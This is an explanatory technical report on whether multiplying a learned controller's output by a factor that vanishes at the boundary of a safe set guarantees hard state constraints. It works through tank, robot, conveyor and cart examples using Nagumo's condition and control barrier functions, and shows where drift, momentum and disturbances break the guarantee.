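# Whether multiplicative output structures can enforce hard constraints on learned controllers

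## What does it mean to multiply a controller's output so that a constraint holds?

A multiplicative output structure is a way to build a limit into a controller that contains a neural network. The designer multiplies the network's output by a factor that is zero at the edge of the permitted states, so the network contributes nothing there, whatever it has learned. Designers hope the controller can then learn freely inside the permitted states without being able to leave them. Whether this works depends on the machine being controlled as much as on the network.

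Control engineers call that machine the plant. It may be a robot arm, a water tank or a car. Its state, x, is the list of numbers that fixes how it will move next under a given command: the level of the tank, say, or the position and speed of the car. The input, u, is whatever the controller can set, such as a pump rate or a motor torque. A feedback controller is a rule u = k(x) that reads the state and returns an input, over and over. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, a survey of one family of safety methods, write the plant as

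dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here f(x) is the drift, the part of the motion that happens without any input, and g(x) gives the strength and direction of the input's effect. Replacing u with k(x) closes the loop, so the state alone determines the motion.

For example, the water level x in a tank must not rise above 2 metres. A pump adds or removes water, changing the level at a rate of u metres per hour, and rain and leaks together change it at a rate d, called the drift. The level then follows dx/dt = u + d.

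In a learned controller, the rule k is a neural network, which is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. In reinforcement learning, the most common method in this field, the controller tries actions, and training adjusts the weights to favour the actions that earned more reward. The evidence that such a controller is safe is mostly a record of trials. Suppose it keeps the tank below the mark on all of 10,000 simulated days. By the usual statistical rule, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to days drawn in the same way as the simulated ones. The network might still turn the pump the wrong way at some untried combination of level and rainfall.

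*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review covering control theory and reinforcement learning, says that reinforcement learning has traditionally adapted well to new contexts but given up formal guarantees. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns humanoid and aerial robots, notes that standard algorithms still optimise task performance without guaranteeing the constraints, either in training or after deployment. The method it extends does respect the constraints throughout learning, but only "with high probability".

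### Hard constraints and penalties

Brunke and colleagues sort safety requirements into three levels. A hard constraint must hold at every time step. A probabilistic constraint must hold with at least a stated probability p. At the weakest level, the designer only encourages the controller to comply, usually by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever it does not.

A learner can still violate a constraint that carries a penalty if doing so raises its total reward. If filling the tank quickly earns 10 points and passing the mark loses 5, the best policy passes the mark. Raising the penalty to 500 makes violations rarer but doesn't eliminate them, because a policy that passes the mark once in a thousand runs loses only half a point per run on average and may gain more than that by working close to the limit.

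A more careful formulation replaces the penalty with a limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), an early method for training large networks under constraints, uses the standard framework of this kind, which limits the expected values of certain quantities, meaning their averages over runs. If the limit is an average of one minute above the mark per run, a policy that spends 90 minutes above it in one run out of 100 and none in the other 99 averages 0.9 minutes and satisfies the limit. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, therefore class this framework among the methods that only encourage compliance. They reserve the term "hard constraint" for one that the system respects at all times, and the rest of this report uses the term in that sense.

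### The safe set

To build a constraint into a formula, the designer first has to write the constraint as a formula. The usual device is a constraint function h(x) that is positive where the state is comfortably permitted, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. For the tank, h(x) = 2 − x does this. If the tank must not run dry either, h(x) = x(2 − x) is zero at both ends and positive between them. For a robot that has to keep clear of a round pillar, the squared distance from the pillar's centre minus the squared radius will do. Ames and colleagues call the set of states with h(x) ≥ 0 the safe set, and its boundary consists of the states with h(x) = 0. (Some authors, Brunke and colleagues among them, use the opposite sign and ask for a function that stays at or below zero.)

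Functions that describe the same safe set can scale a controller's output by different amounts. For example, 2 − x, 10(2 − x) and (2 − x)³ all change sign at x = 2 m, so any of them can describe the same constraint. But at x = 1.5 m they would multiply the output by 0.5, 5 and 0.125.

The designer wants forward invariance: if the system starts in the safe set, it stays there. Ames and colleagues define safety this way. *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (2026) uses a slightly looser definition, in which a system is safe if some forward-invariant set lies inside the set of states that the specification permits. The difference matters because the invariant set can be much smaller than the permitted set. A rule that restricts only position permits a car to be one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 30 metres per second, but no brakes could stop the car in time. A usable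 h(x) for the car must exclude such states, so it must depend on speed as well as distance.

### The product form

With h(x) in hand, the structure is short. Let N(x) be the raw output of the network, and let a(x) be a fallback command that the designer fixes in advance and that training never touches. The controller is

u(x) = a(x) + h(x)N(x).

On the boundary, h(x) = 0, so the second term is zero and u(x) = a(x). This holds for any network weights, including random ones, as long as N(x) is finite. In the tank example, a(x) = 0 and h(x) = 2 − x, so at a level of 1.5 metres a raw output of 0.8 becomes a pump rate of 0.4. At 2 metres the pump rate is 0, even if the raw output is 800.

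This proof is complete, but it only fixes the command at the boundary, whatever the network's weights. It doesn't limit how abruptly the command changes on the way there. If the raw output never exceeds some bound M in size, then u(x) differs from the fallback command a(x) by at most M·h(x). When the water is a centimetre below the mark, the network can shift the pump rate by at most 0.01 if M = 1, but by up to 10 if M = 1,000. With the larger bound, the whole change to the fallback command can happen just below the mark. Training can increase M unless the designer also caps the raw output.

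The multiplication makes the controller output the fallback command a(x) at the edge of the safe set, but it doesn't ensure that this command is a good one. The usual choice is zero, which is sensible for a pump, or for a robot whose input is a velocity, because both then stop. For a hovering drone whose input is thrust, zero would make it fall, so a(x) would have to be at least the thrust that holds the drone up.

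### Where the form comes from

The same algebra was used earlier to solve differential equations numerically. A differential equation describes how an unknown function changes from point to point, and boundary conditions fix the function's value at the edges, as when the two ends of a heated rod are held at known temperatures. In *Artificial Neural Networks for Solving Ordinary and Partial Differential Equations*, Lagaris, Likas and Fotiadis (1998) proposed a trial solution with two parts. The first part meets the boundary conditions and has no adjustable parameters, while the second contains the network in a form that cannot affect those conditions.

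For a first-order differential equation on the interval from 0 to 1, with the value A prescribed at x = 0, Lagaris and colleagues write the trial solution as A + xN(x), where N(x) is the network's output. At x = 0 the network's term is zero, which leaves A. With values A and B prescribed at the two ends, the form becomes A(1 − x) + Bx + x(1 − x)N(x). If both the value and the slope are prescribed at x = 0, the factor multiplying N(x) has to be x², because a single factor of x would let the network's output change the slope. For a square region the factor is x(1 − x)y(1 − y), which is zero along all four sides.

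Training then only has to fit the differential equation, so a constrained problem becomes an unconstrained one, which is much easier to handle. In the first test problem, the trial solution is 1 + xN(x), the network has ten hidden units, and training reduces the squared error in the equation at ten evenly spaced points. The boundary value is exact for any weights, but the equation holds only approximately, to a degree that depends on training. The evidence for the solution's accuracy between the ten points is a comparison with the known answer.

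These ideas attracted little notice at the time. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for partial differential equations in computational mechanics*, date the first neural solvers to 1990, 1994 and 1998 and attribute the neglect to a lack of suitable hardware and software. The name "physics-informed neural networks" dates from 2019, and they attribute the recent revival to faster computers, better learning algorithms and software that computes derivatives automatically. The revived field also distinguishes penalties from hard constraints. Henkes, Wessels and Mahnken (2021), in *Physics informed neural networks for continuum micromechanics*, call boundary conditions soft when a term in the training error penalises a mismatch at the boundary. They call them hard when the solution has the form G(x) + D(x)N(x), where N is the network's output, G extends the prescribed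 boundary values smoothly into the interior and D is a smooth distance function. Where D is zero, the solution equals G whatever the network outputs.

A distance function is easy to write for a square but awkward for most other shapes. Sukumar and Srivastava (2021) address this problem in *Exact imposition of boundary conditions with distance functions*. They credit Kantorovich with the idea of building a solution from the distance to the boundary, and Rvachev with extending it to other kinds of boundary condition. Their trial solution is g + φN, where g matches the prescribed values and φ is an approximate distance, zero on the boundary and positive inside. They prefer an approximation because the true distance has creases at interior points equally far from two parts of the edge, and a function with creases is unsuitable for an equation with second derivatives. When a boundary has several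 pieces, they combine the distances to each piece. For two pieces, φ₁φ₂/(φ₁ + φ₂) is zero wherever either distance is zero, so one multiplier covers both. They build such a function for an outline of Bhutan with 291 corners. They also report gains in training and accuracy over solvers that put the boundary conditions into the training error, though how a factor that goes to zero affects learning in a controller is a separate question.

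A designer can use the same construction for a controller, replacing φ with h(x) and g with a(x), and the same algebra proves that the network's term disappears. However, the constraint is no longer on the quantity being multiplied. In the differential-equation problem, the formula outputs the rod's temperature, and the constraint requires that temperature to equal A at the rod's end. A controller outputs a pump rate, while the constraint is on the water level.

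### Limits on the output and limits on the state

Some constraints apply directly to a controller's output, and for these the kind of proof used for the solver is enough. For example, if a motor has a maximum permitted torque u_max, the designer can set u = u_max tanh(N), where tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The magnitude of the command then stays within u_max for every state and all weights. This proof assumes nothing about the plant, so the limit on the command holds whatever robot the motor drives.

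A limit on the state differs from a limit on the command because the state depends on the plant's starting point and its own drift as well as the commands so far. Brunke and colleagues remark that designers typically treat input constraints as hard, while state constraints may be soft.

The product form has a foot on each side of this line. That u(x) equals a(x) on the boundary is a fact about the output, and it holds by arithmetic, just as the torque limit does. That the state never leaves the safe set is a claim about the plant. Put the controller into the equation for the plant, and on the boundary the motion is

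dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)a(x).

On the boundary the network has no effect, so the plant moves only under its own drift and the fallback command. The state stays inside only if that motion does not point outwards (the exact conditions need some care). Suppose that rain raises the tank's level by 0.1 metres an hour and the fallback is to switch the pump off. When the water reaches the mark, the pump is off, as the proof requires, but the level keeps rising at the same rate, however well the network is trained.

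Even without such drift, inertia can make the product form fail. Suppose a controller applies a force to a cart on a frictionless track, and the cart must not pass a wall. If the controller multiplies its force by the distance to the wall, it applies no force at the wall, so a cart that arrives there at one metre per second keeps that speed. The force changes the velocity, which then changes the position a moment later. Bouvier and colleagues study constraints of this type with a method that is related to the product form but does not multiply by h(x). Their method makes the learned policy a simple linear-type function of the state in a buffer region before the limit, and trains it to slow the system down there. They acknowledge that some violations are physically impossible to prevent, because no controller can remove inertia instantly. Their guarantee covers only trajectories that enter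 the buffer slowly enough.

The tank example is easier to fix. If the fallback command pumps water out at 0.1 metres an hour, the level stops at the mark, again for any weights. But the designer now needs to know that rain will never add water faster than that, which no property of the network can establish. Brunke and colleagues argue that safety guarantees in general can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement, which here include a limit on rainfall.

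## When does an output that vanishes at the boundary keep the system inside?

A tank with no rain or leaks needs no limit on rainfall. If a plant has no drift, and its input directly sets the rate at which h changes, the product form keeps the state in the safe set for any bounded network. Control engineers say that such a constraint has relative degree one, because they have to differentiate h only once before the input appears. (The cart, whose input is a force, has relative degree two, and its momentum defeats the argument below.)

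The algebra is simpler for a small wheeled robot than for the tank. The robot must not cross a line painted on the floor, and x is its distance from the line in metres, positive on the permitted side and negative beyond it, so the constraint function is h(x) = x. The robot follows speed commands immediately, so the plant is x' = u, where x' means dx/dt and a positive command moves the robot away from the line. With a fallback command of zero, the controller is u = xN(x) and the closed loop is x' = xN(x).

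### Why the robot never reaches the line

Suppose the raw output N never exceeds M in size. While x is positive, the robot can approach the line no faster than Mx, so x' + Mx ≥ 0. Multiplying this inequality by exp(Mt), which is always positive, turns its left side into the rate of change of x·exp(Mt). That quantity therefore never decreases. At the start it equals the initial distance x0, so at every later time

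x(t) ≥ x0 exp(−Mt).

The right side is positive at every finite time. The derivation assumed that x had stayed positive so far, but reaching zero for the first time would contradict the bound, so x never reaches zero in finite time. If the robot starts 1 metre away and M = 2, it is still at least about 2.5 millimetres from the line after 3 seconds. After 10 seconds the bound is about 2 nanometres, so in practice a robot that keeps heading for the line ends up on it.

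The same conclusion also follows without calculation. The commanded speed is zero on the line, so a robot that starts there stays there, and x = 0 for all time is a solution of the equation. If a robot that started 1 metre away reached the line at noon, two different solutions would pass through the same state at the same moment. This cannot happen when the right side of the equation is locally Lipschitz, which means that near any state, a change in x changes the speed by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Each starting state then has exactly one trajectory, a standard result stated in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (Mestres, Cortés and Sontag, 2025).

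Networks made of the usual units are locally Lipschitz, and they stay so when multiplied by a smooth h. By contrast, Mestres and colleagues point out that a safe controller that solves an optimisation problem at each state can fail to be locally Lipschitz, or even continuous.

It isn't enough for the factor to be zero on the boundary. Replace x by √x and let the network output −M, so that x' = −M√x. The rate of change of √x is then x'/(2√x) = −M/2, which is constant. So √x falls steadily from √x0, and the robot reaches the line at

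t = 2√x0/M.

With the square-root factor and M = 2, a robot 1 metre from the boundary can reach it in 1 second. Each halving of the distance takes about 30% less time than the one before, so infinitely many halvings fit into that second. With the plain factor, each halving takes at least 0.35 seconds, so the robot never arrives, because it would need infinitely many of them. The square root fails the Lipschitz condition at zero because it is infinitely steep there.

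The robot arrives with zero speed, so it has not yet broken the constraint, but the equation no longer determines what happens next. If the designer extends the factor beyond the line as √|x|, the robot satisfies the equation whether it stays on the line or crosses it at any later time. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) gives an exact test for the equation w' = −μ(w), where μ is zero at w = 0 and positive just below it. A solution can leave zero downwards only if the integral of 1/μ(w) over a short interval below zero is finite, because that integral is the time the departure takes. The integral is finite for μ(w) = M√|w| and infinite for μ(w) = M|w|.

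### Nagumo's condition

For a plant with many states, the general criterion comes from Nagumo, who published it in the 1940s. Ames and colleagues report that mathematicians rediscovered it around 1970 and that researchers verifying computer-controlled systems apparently did so again in the 2000s. Write h' for the rate at which h changes as the plant moves. If trajectories are unique and the gradient of h (its slope in each direction of the state) is not zero anywhere on the boundary, then the safe set is forward invariant exactly when

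h' ≥ 0 at every state on the boundary.

This is the exact form of the requirement that the motion must not point outwards at the edge. For the full product form, the chain rule gives

h' = ∇h·(f + ga) + h(∇h·g)N,

where ∇h is the gradient. On the boundary the second term is zero, so Nagumo's condition reduces to ∇h·(f + ga) ≥ 0. A designer who knows f and g can therefore check it before training begins, and the answer covers every bounded, locally Lipschitz network that training could produce. The robot passes with nothing to spare, since h' = 0 on the line.

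Ames and colleagues note that an earlier statement of the main theorem on control barrier functions left out the requirement on the gradient, though the proof relied on it. Konda and colleagues use the plant x' = −1 and the function h(x) = x³ to show what can go wrong without it. Here h' = −3x², which is zero at x = 0, so the boundary test passes even though the plant crosses the boundary at speed 1. The function x³ would be harmless as a multiplier, because it reduces the command near the boundary even more than x does, but it is useless as a test function because it is flat at the boundary, which makes h' zero there whatever the plant is doing.

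Corners need care too, because the boundary has no single gradient there. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two states and a diamond-shaped safe set, |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1. The input moves only x₁, while x₂ changes at the rate −x₁ + 5x₂. On the two upper sides of the diamond, a strong enough sideways command brings the state back in. At the top corner, x₂ rises at a rate of 5, and steering away from either upper side takes the state out over the other. Nagumo's theorem has a version for corners, which appears in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021). This version requires the motion at each boundary state to lie in the tangent cone, roughly the set of directions that do not lead out of the safe set. A plant standing still always satisfies this, so without drift the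 product form is safe at corners as well.

However, the factor has to be zero along the whole boundary. The robot's boundary is a single point, but in a system with two states the boundary is a curve, and a trajectory can go around a single point where the factor is zero. *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* (Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) studies a related case, in which a network represents the motion itself and its output is exactly zero at a few chosen points throughout training. On a standard model of competing species with four such points, the network's test error was up to about five times lower than that of an unconstrained one. The experiment didn't test whether trajectories stay inside a region.

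### The barrier condition

Nagumo's condition applies only on the boundary, which makes it awkward to design controllers with. According to *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions* (2024), researchers developed control barrier functions because of this difficulty. Konda and colleagues add that a rule active only on such a thin set can make the controller jump and leave it sensitive to model and sensor errors.

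The barrier condition spreads the requirement over the whole safe set:

h' ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. (The general version replaces αh with any increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) With α = 2, h may fall at up to 2 per second when h = 1, and at up to 0.02 per second when h = 0.01. On the boundary it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition again. Multiplying by exp(αt), as before, gives h(t) ≥ h(0)exp(−αt). A control barrier function is a function h for which, at every state, some available input satisfies the condition. The definition requires only that such an input exists, so the controller still has to choose it.

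If there is no drift, a bounded network in the product form always produces an input that satisfies h' ≥ −αh for some α. With f = 0 and a = 0, the chain rule gives h' = h(∇h·g)N, so the inequality holds whenever |(∇h·g)N| ≤ α on the safe set. For the robot, ∇h·g = 1, so α = M works. The controller doesn't have to solve anything while the robot runs, but the designer can choose α only by capping the network's output.

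On an unbounded safe set, (∇h·g)N may be unbounded even if N is bounded. The choice of h also matters more there. In *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, Mestres and Cortés (2024) give an example of two functions that describe the same unbounded safe set, only one of which is a control barrier function. They contrast this with closed and bounded sets, where any function that describes the set and has a non-zero gradient on its boundary is a control barrier function, provided some controller can keep the plant inside.

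The product form also imposes the mirror-image condition h' ≤ αh, which safety does not require, so it slows the robot's retreat from the line as much as its approach. With M = 2, a robot 1 centimetre from the line can move away at no more than 2 centimetres a second, and needs at least 2.3 seconds to get 1 metre away. This is a nuisance when the floor is still, but dangerous when something carries the robot towards the line.

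### Drift

Put the robot on a conveyor belt that moves towards the line at 0.1 metres per second, and let the network's output be at most 2. The closed loop is now

x' = −0.1 + xN.

The network's best output is 2, which gives x' = −0.1 + 2x. This is negative whenever x is below 0.05, so a robot within 5 centimetres of the line will cross it whatever the network outputs. From 4 centimetres away, the robot crosses after 0.8 seconds if the network outputs 2 throughout, and after 0.4 seconds if it outputs 0.

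The motor is strong enough to overcome the belt. Without the factor, a command of 2 would move the robot at twenty times the belt's speed. At 4 centimetres from the line, the factor reduces that command to 0.08 metres per second, which is less than the belt's 0.1. The factor therefore leaves the controller unable to resist the belt near the line, where resistance is most needed.

A larger cap on the network's output narrows the zone where the robot can't avoid crossing the line, but doesn't remove it. The zone's width is the drift divided by the cap, so with a cap of 20 it is still 5 millimetres wide. An output of 0.1/x would hold the robot still at any distance x from the line, because x times 0.1/x is always 0.1, which cancels the drift. But this output grows without limit near the line, so no bounded network can produce it.

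Starting outside the hopeless zone does not make the robot safe by construction either. From 1 metre away, a network that outputs −2 takes it over the line in about 1.5 seconds, while one that outputs 2 takes it safely away. Safety therefore still depends on what the network has learned, which the multiplication was supposed to prevent.

Zhang and colleagues state the general test behind this example. For a smooth function and an unlimited input, the barrier condition fails if the boundary contains a state where the input has no effect on h and the drift points outwards. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) gives the corresponding requirement for the whole state space, that the drift alone must satisfy the barrier condition wherever the input has no effect on h. In most plants such states are exceptions. In the product form, if N counts as the input and the fallback command as part of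 the drift, the input's effect on h' is h(∇h·g), which is zero along the entire boundary. The drift, including the fallback command, must therefore satisfy the barrier condition by itself at every boundary state.

### Cancelling a known drift

The simplest repair is a fallback command that opposes the drift, which also worked for the tank. With a = 0.1, the closed loop is again x' = xN, so the proof for the robot without a belt applies unchanged.

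As with the rain, the repair depends on how well the designer knows the drift. If the belt actually runs at 0.12, a drift of −0.02 remains and the hopeless zone returns, now 1 centimetre wide. Overestimating the drift is safe. With a = 0.15 and a belt speed of 0.1, the robot on the line moves inwards at 0.05 metres per second. But it can no longer stay close to the line, because even with N = −2 it settles 2.5 centimetres away. A designer who is unsure of the drift should therefore use the largest plausible value and accept the lost space. Nagumo's condition applies only at the boundary, so a(x) can shrink to zero further inside.

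### Scaling only the outward part of the command

Another repair is to apply the factor only to commands that point towards the boundary:

u = N when N ≥ 0, and u = xN when N < 0.

The network can now use the motor's full power to move away from the line. At 4 centimetres, its largest inward command is 2 instead of 0.08, which easily overcomes the belt. But the structure does not require an inward command, and if the network outputs zero on the line, the belt still carries the robot across. To guarantee that the robot stays inside, the designer has to combine one-sided scaling with a fallback large enough to offset the drift. With a = 0.1, the closed loop then satisfies x' ≥ −Mx for any network whose output stays within M.

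Unlike the plain factor, one-sided scaling also requires knowing which direction a command moves the plant. Suppose the robot's motor is wired backwards, so that x' = −u. Without drift, the plain factor still works, because x' = −xN is never below −Mx. One-sided scaling, however, reduces the harmless commands and passes the dangerous ones at full strength.

Ames and colleagues describe a similar repair, a filter that changes a proposed command only as much as the barrier condition requires. For the robot on the belt, the filter outputs the larger of the network's command and 0.1 − αx. It leaves inward commands unchanged if they are strong enough, and at the line its output is always at least 0.1. The formula includes the drift, so the designer has to know it here too, and the basic version assumes that the input has no limits.

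### A margin for bounded disturbances

Often the designer knows only an upper bound on the disturbance. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) showed in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* that a somewhat enlarged version of the safe set can then remain invariant. Kolathaya and Ames (2018) made the enlargement explicit in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*. They call a safe set input-to-state safe if some larger set is forward invariant when a disturbance is added to the command. The larger set must exceed the original by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance and shrinks to zero as the disturbance does. They observe that engineers usually dealt with such errors by adding a buffer, without a method for calculating its size.

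Kolathaya and Ames begin with the plant x' = −x + x²u, for which a small disturbance has a large effect. The state x must not exceed 2. A command of zero is safe, since x then decays, and a product-form controller with a zero fallback would output this command at x = 2. But if a disturbance adds 1 to the command there, x starts to rise at a rate of 2 and, in the equation, becomes infinite within 0.7 seconds. Kolathaya and Ames replace the zero command with u = −x², which pushes hardest where the disturbance has the most effect. By their bound, x then stays below 2 + d²/4 for disturbances up to size d, so below 2.25 when d = 1.

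Suppose the belt's speed varies and may reach 0.1 metres per second in either direction. A controller that satisfies u ≥ −2x on both sides of the line can let the robot drift past it, but by no more than 0.1/2 = 0.05 metres. It seems the designer could draw the line 5 centimetres early.

For the product form, this is not enough. If the factor is x − 0.05, a network that outputs zero lets the belt carry the robot across the whole margin in half a second. The result of Kolathaya and Ames requires the inequality to hold in an open region that extends beyond the safe set, where it forces the controller to push back harder the further out the state is. The factor supplies no such push. The fallback can supply it:

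u = max(x − 0.05, 0)·N + 2·max(0.05 − x, 0).

Inside the margin, the network has no influence, and the fallback pushes the robot inward. This push grows from zero at the margin's inner edge to 0.1, the belt's top speed, at the real line. The robot then never crosses the line, for any bounded network and any disturbance up to 0.1. The designer needs to know the disturbance bound and which direction is inward, and the motor must be able to deliver the push.

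Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees*, avoid the need for a known disturbance bound by adding a term that behaves like 1/h to the barrier condition. Unlike a vanishing factor, this term grows without limit as the state nears the boundary, so it eventually exceeds any bounded disturbance, even one of unknown size. They acknowledge that the method needs large power near the boundary, and a real motor's power is limited. They support the method with a proof and two simulated examples.

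### Starting outside

So far the state has started inside, but errors in the model or the sensors can put it outside, where the plain factor does harm. Suppose there is no belt, the robot is 1 centimetre beyond the line, at x = −0.01, and the network outputs 2. This output would move a robot inside the permitted area away from the line and further into that area, but here the factor x is negative, so it drives the robot further out. The distance from the line grows as 0.01·exp(2t), and after 3 seconds the robot is about 4 metres past it.

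This doesn't contradict the invariance proof, which concerns only trajectories that start inside. Konda and colleagues use nearly the same plant to distinguish staying in a set from returning to it. Their example is x' = x, which is the product form with the network output fixed at 1. The states with x ≥ 0 form an invariant set, and every state outside moves away from it. No standard barrier condition can hold on the whole line for this plant, so they prove invariance with a weaker condition that does not require the state to return.

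Designers can change the factor outside the safe set, but that alone doesn't reliably bring the robot back. The table gives the robot's position 3 seconds after it starts from x = −0.01 with no drift.

| Controller | N = 2 | N = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| xN | −4.03 m | −0.000025 m |
| max(x, 0)·N | −0.01 m | −0.01 m |
| \|x\|N | −0.000025 m | −4.03 m |
| max(x, 0)·N + 2·max(−x, 0) | −0.000025 m | −0.000025 m |

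Clipping the factor at zero stops the robot from driving itself farther out, but leaves it outside the line. On the belt, nothing would oppose the drift, and the robot would be 31 centimetres past the line after 3 seconds. Taking the factor's absolute value preserves the sign of the command, so the robot returns if the network outputs the right sign but otherwise moves farther away. The last controller in the table switches the network off outside the line and lets the fallback bring the robot back, whatever the network outputs.

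The barrier condition provides this return if it holds outside the safe set as well as inside. At h = −0.01 with α = 2, the condition h' ≥ −αh becomes h' ≥ 0.02, so h must rise. After 3 seconds the robot can be at most 0.025 millimetres past the line, compared with 4 metres for the plain factor. Ames and colleagues stress that this is valuable in practice, because noise and modelling errors may push a real system out of a set it would never leave in theory. However, the condition guarantees only that the robot approaches the line. To cross back in finite time, the robot needs an inward push that is still positive at the line.

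Definitions differ on where the condition must hold. Ames and colleagues impose it on a region around the safe set and obtain both invariance and return to the set. Mestres and Cortés impose it only inside the safe set, which is enough for invariance but does not guarantee that a state that has already left will return. A designer who relies on recovery therefore has to check which version a proof uses.

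According to *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021), a disturbance that fades to zero as the state nears the safe set does not prevent the state from returning to it, but with a small constant disturbance, the state converges to a larger set instead.

Bringing the state back to the safe set also requires spare control authority, which a motor working at its limit does not have. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a way to reserve some for plants with linear dynamics. The designer computes a set within which the controller can keep the state despite an artificial disturbance, then certifies only a scaled-down copy of that set as safe. If the state leaves the smaller set, the controller can use the authority reserved for the artificial disturbance to bring it back. The proof of return covers only states within the larger set, and the smaller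 certified set makes the filter more restrictive.

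## What do momentum, sampled control and measurement error do to the guarantee?

The proof for the wheeled robot assumed that the robot reaches a commanded speed immediately, that the controller updates its command continuously, and that the robot's distance from the line is measured exactly. No real machine meets all three assumptions. Momentum weakens the guarantee most, because the vanishing factor then removes the force that should stop the machine.

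The cart on its frictionless track now has a mass of 1 kilogram and is sliding towards the wall. Let x be its distance from the wall, v its velocity (negative when it approaches) and u the force on it, so that x' = v and v' = u. The constraint function h = x has first derivative v and second derivative u, so the constraint has relative degree two.

For this plant, the barrier condition h' ≥ −αh becomes v ≥ −αx. This is a requirement on the state, so if it fails, no command can make it true at that moment. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses the same plant to show that even an unlimited force cannot enforce the condition.

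### Braking that fades at the wall

In the product form with a zero fallback, the force is u = xN. If the network's output N is at most 5, the strongest braking at distance x from the wall is 5x. While the mass brakes this hard, v² − 5x² stays constant, because both terms change at the rate 10xv. A mass that starts 1 metre away therefore stops before the wall only if its initial speed is below √5, or 2.24 metres per second. With constant braking of 5, v² − 10x stays constant instead, and the limit rises to √10, or 3.16 metres per second. A mass that starts at 3 metres per second would stop 10 centimetres short of the wall with constant braking, but would hit it at 2 metres per second with braking of 5x.

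The gap widens close to the wall, as the highest speeds from which the mass can still stop show.

| Distance from the wall | Braking of 5x | Constant braking of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.24 m/s | 3.16 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0.22 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 1 cm | 0.022 m/s | 0.32 m/s |

These figures assume a network that brakes as hard as it can. If the network outputs −5 instead, even a mass that starts at rest 1 metre from the wall hits it within 0.7 seconds, at 2.24 metres per second. The wheeled robot, by contrast, could not cross its line under any bounded network.

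The number of times a constraint must be differentiated depends on how detailed the model is. The wheeled robot's motor takes time to reach a commanded speed. If v' = (u − v)/τ, where τ is the motor's time constant, the line constraint also has relative degree two. The earlier proof no longer applies, but its conclusion still holds if the network's output is bounded tightly enough. Let p = v/x. With u = xN, this ratio changes at the rate (N − p)/τ − p². When p = −1/(2τ) and N is at least −M, the rate is at least (1 − 4τM)/(4τ²), which is not negative if 4τM ≤ 1. A robot that starts from rest then always satisfies v ≥ −x/(2τ), so it never reaches the line. For M = 2, the guarantee holds for time constants up to an eighth of a second. With a time constant of half a second, a network that constantly outputs −2 drives the robot over the line.

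### A safe set that includes speed

A mass that approaches at speed |v| and brakes at b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. The designer can build this into the constraint function:

h(x, v) = x − v²/(2b) while the mass approaches, and h = x otherwise.

With b = 5, a mass moving at 3 metres per second must be at least 0.9 metres away. The force u now appears in the first derivative of h, which is h' = |v|(u/b − 1) during an approach. Nagumo's condition requires u ≥ b on the boundary, which means full braking.

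The product form then works again, provided that the fallback is full braking and not zero:

u = 5 + h(x, v)N.

On the boundary of the safe set, the network has no influence, and the mass brakes at 5 until it stops exactly at the wall. Inside the set, h' = |v|hN/5, so the barrier condition holds as long as the network's output and the speed are both bounded. If the sum of the fallback and the network's term exceeds what the brakes can deliver, the designer can cap it at 5 without affecting the proof. With a zero fallback, h' would be −|v| on the boundary, and the state would leave the safe set immediately.

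This version leaves no braking in reserve. If the brakes deliver 4 instead of 5, a mass that starts braking 0.9 metres from the wall at 3 metres per second hits it at 1.3 metres per second. A car's brakes lose more than that on a slippery road. The designer can use b = 4 in the formula while keeping the fallback at 5, so that braking from 3 metres per second starts 1.125 metres from the wall.

A different construction limits the approach speed in proportion to distance. Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés (2025) apply it to regions with straight edges, including non-convex ones, in *Safe Control of Second-Order Systems with Linear Constraints*. For each edge they add the requirement v ≥ ε − γx, where x is the distance from the edge, v is the velocity away from it, and γ and ε are positive constants. This requirement rules out some velocities, but with suitable constants every permitted position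 remains available at some velocity.

If the mass follows this limit with a very small ε, it needs a braking force of γ²x. If the brakes can deliver at most 5 and the track is 1 metre long, γ can be at most √5, so the top speed at 1 metre is 2.24 metres per second. The fading brake gives the same top speed because its force is also proportional to distance. The stopping-distance formula gives a higher limit of 3.16 metres per second.

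### Input limits and control-invariant sets

A set is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted input keeps the plant in the set forever. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) calls the largest such set the viability kernel. From any state outside it, the plant fails in finite time whatever the controller does, even if the state looks harmless. For the mass with a braking limit of 5, the kernel is the set of states whose stopping distance fits in the space left. Halving the braking limit doubles every stopping distance, so the kernel depends on the motor as well as the plant.

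Alyaseen and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a proposed set may fail to be control-invariant. A suitable input may exist but exceed the actuator's limit, which a stronger actuator fixes, or no input of any size may work, in which case the designer needs a different set. They prove that their construction avoids the second problem when the actuators can produce an acceleration in every direction. For a bounded region, some finite actuator strength is then enough.

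The kernel is hard to compute for complicated plants. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) uses an established shortcut. The designer finds a small set of states, such as those near a hover, within which a simple backup controller can certainly keep the machine. While the machine runs, the computer simulates the backup controller from the current state. If the simulated path reaches the small set in time without breaking the constraint, the current state counts as safe. For the mass, the backup controller is full braking, and the test reproduces the stopping-distance rule.

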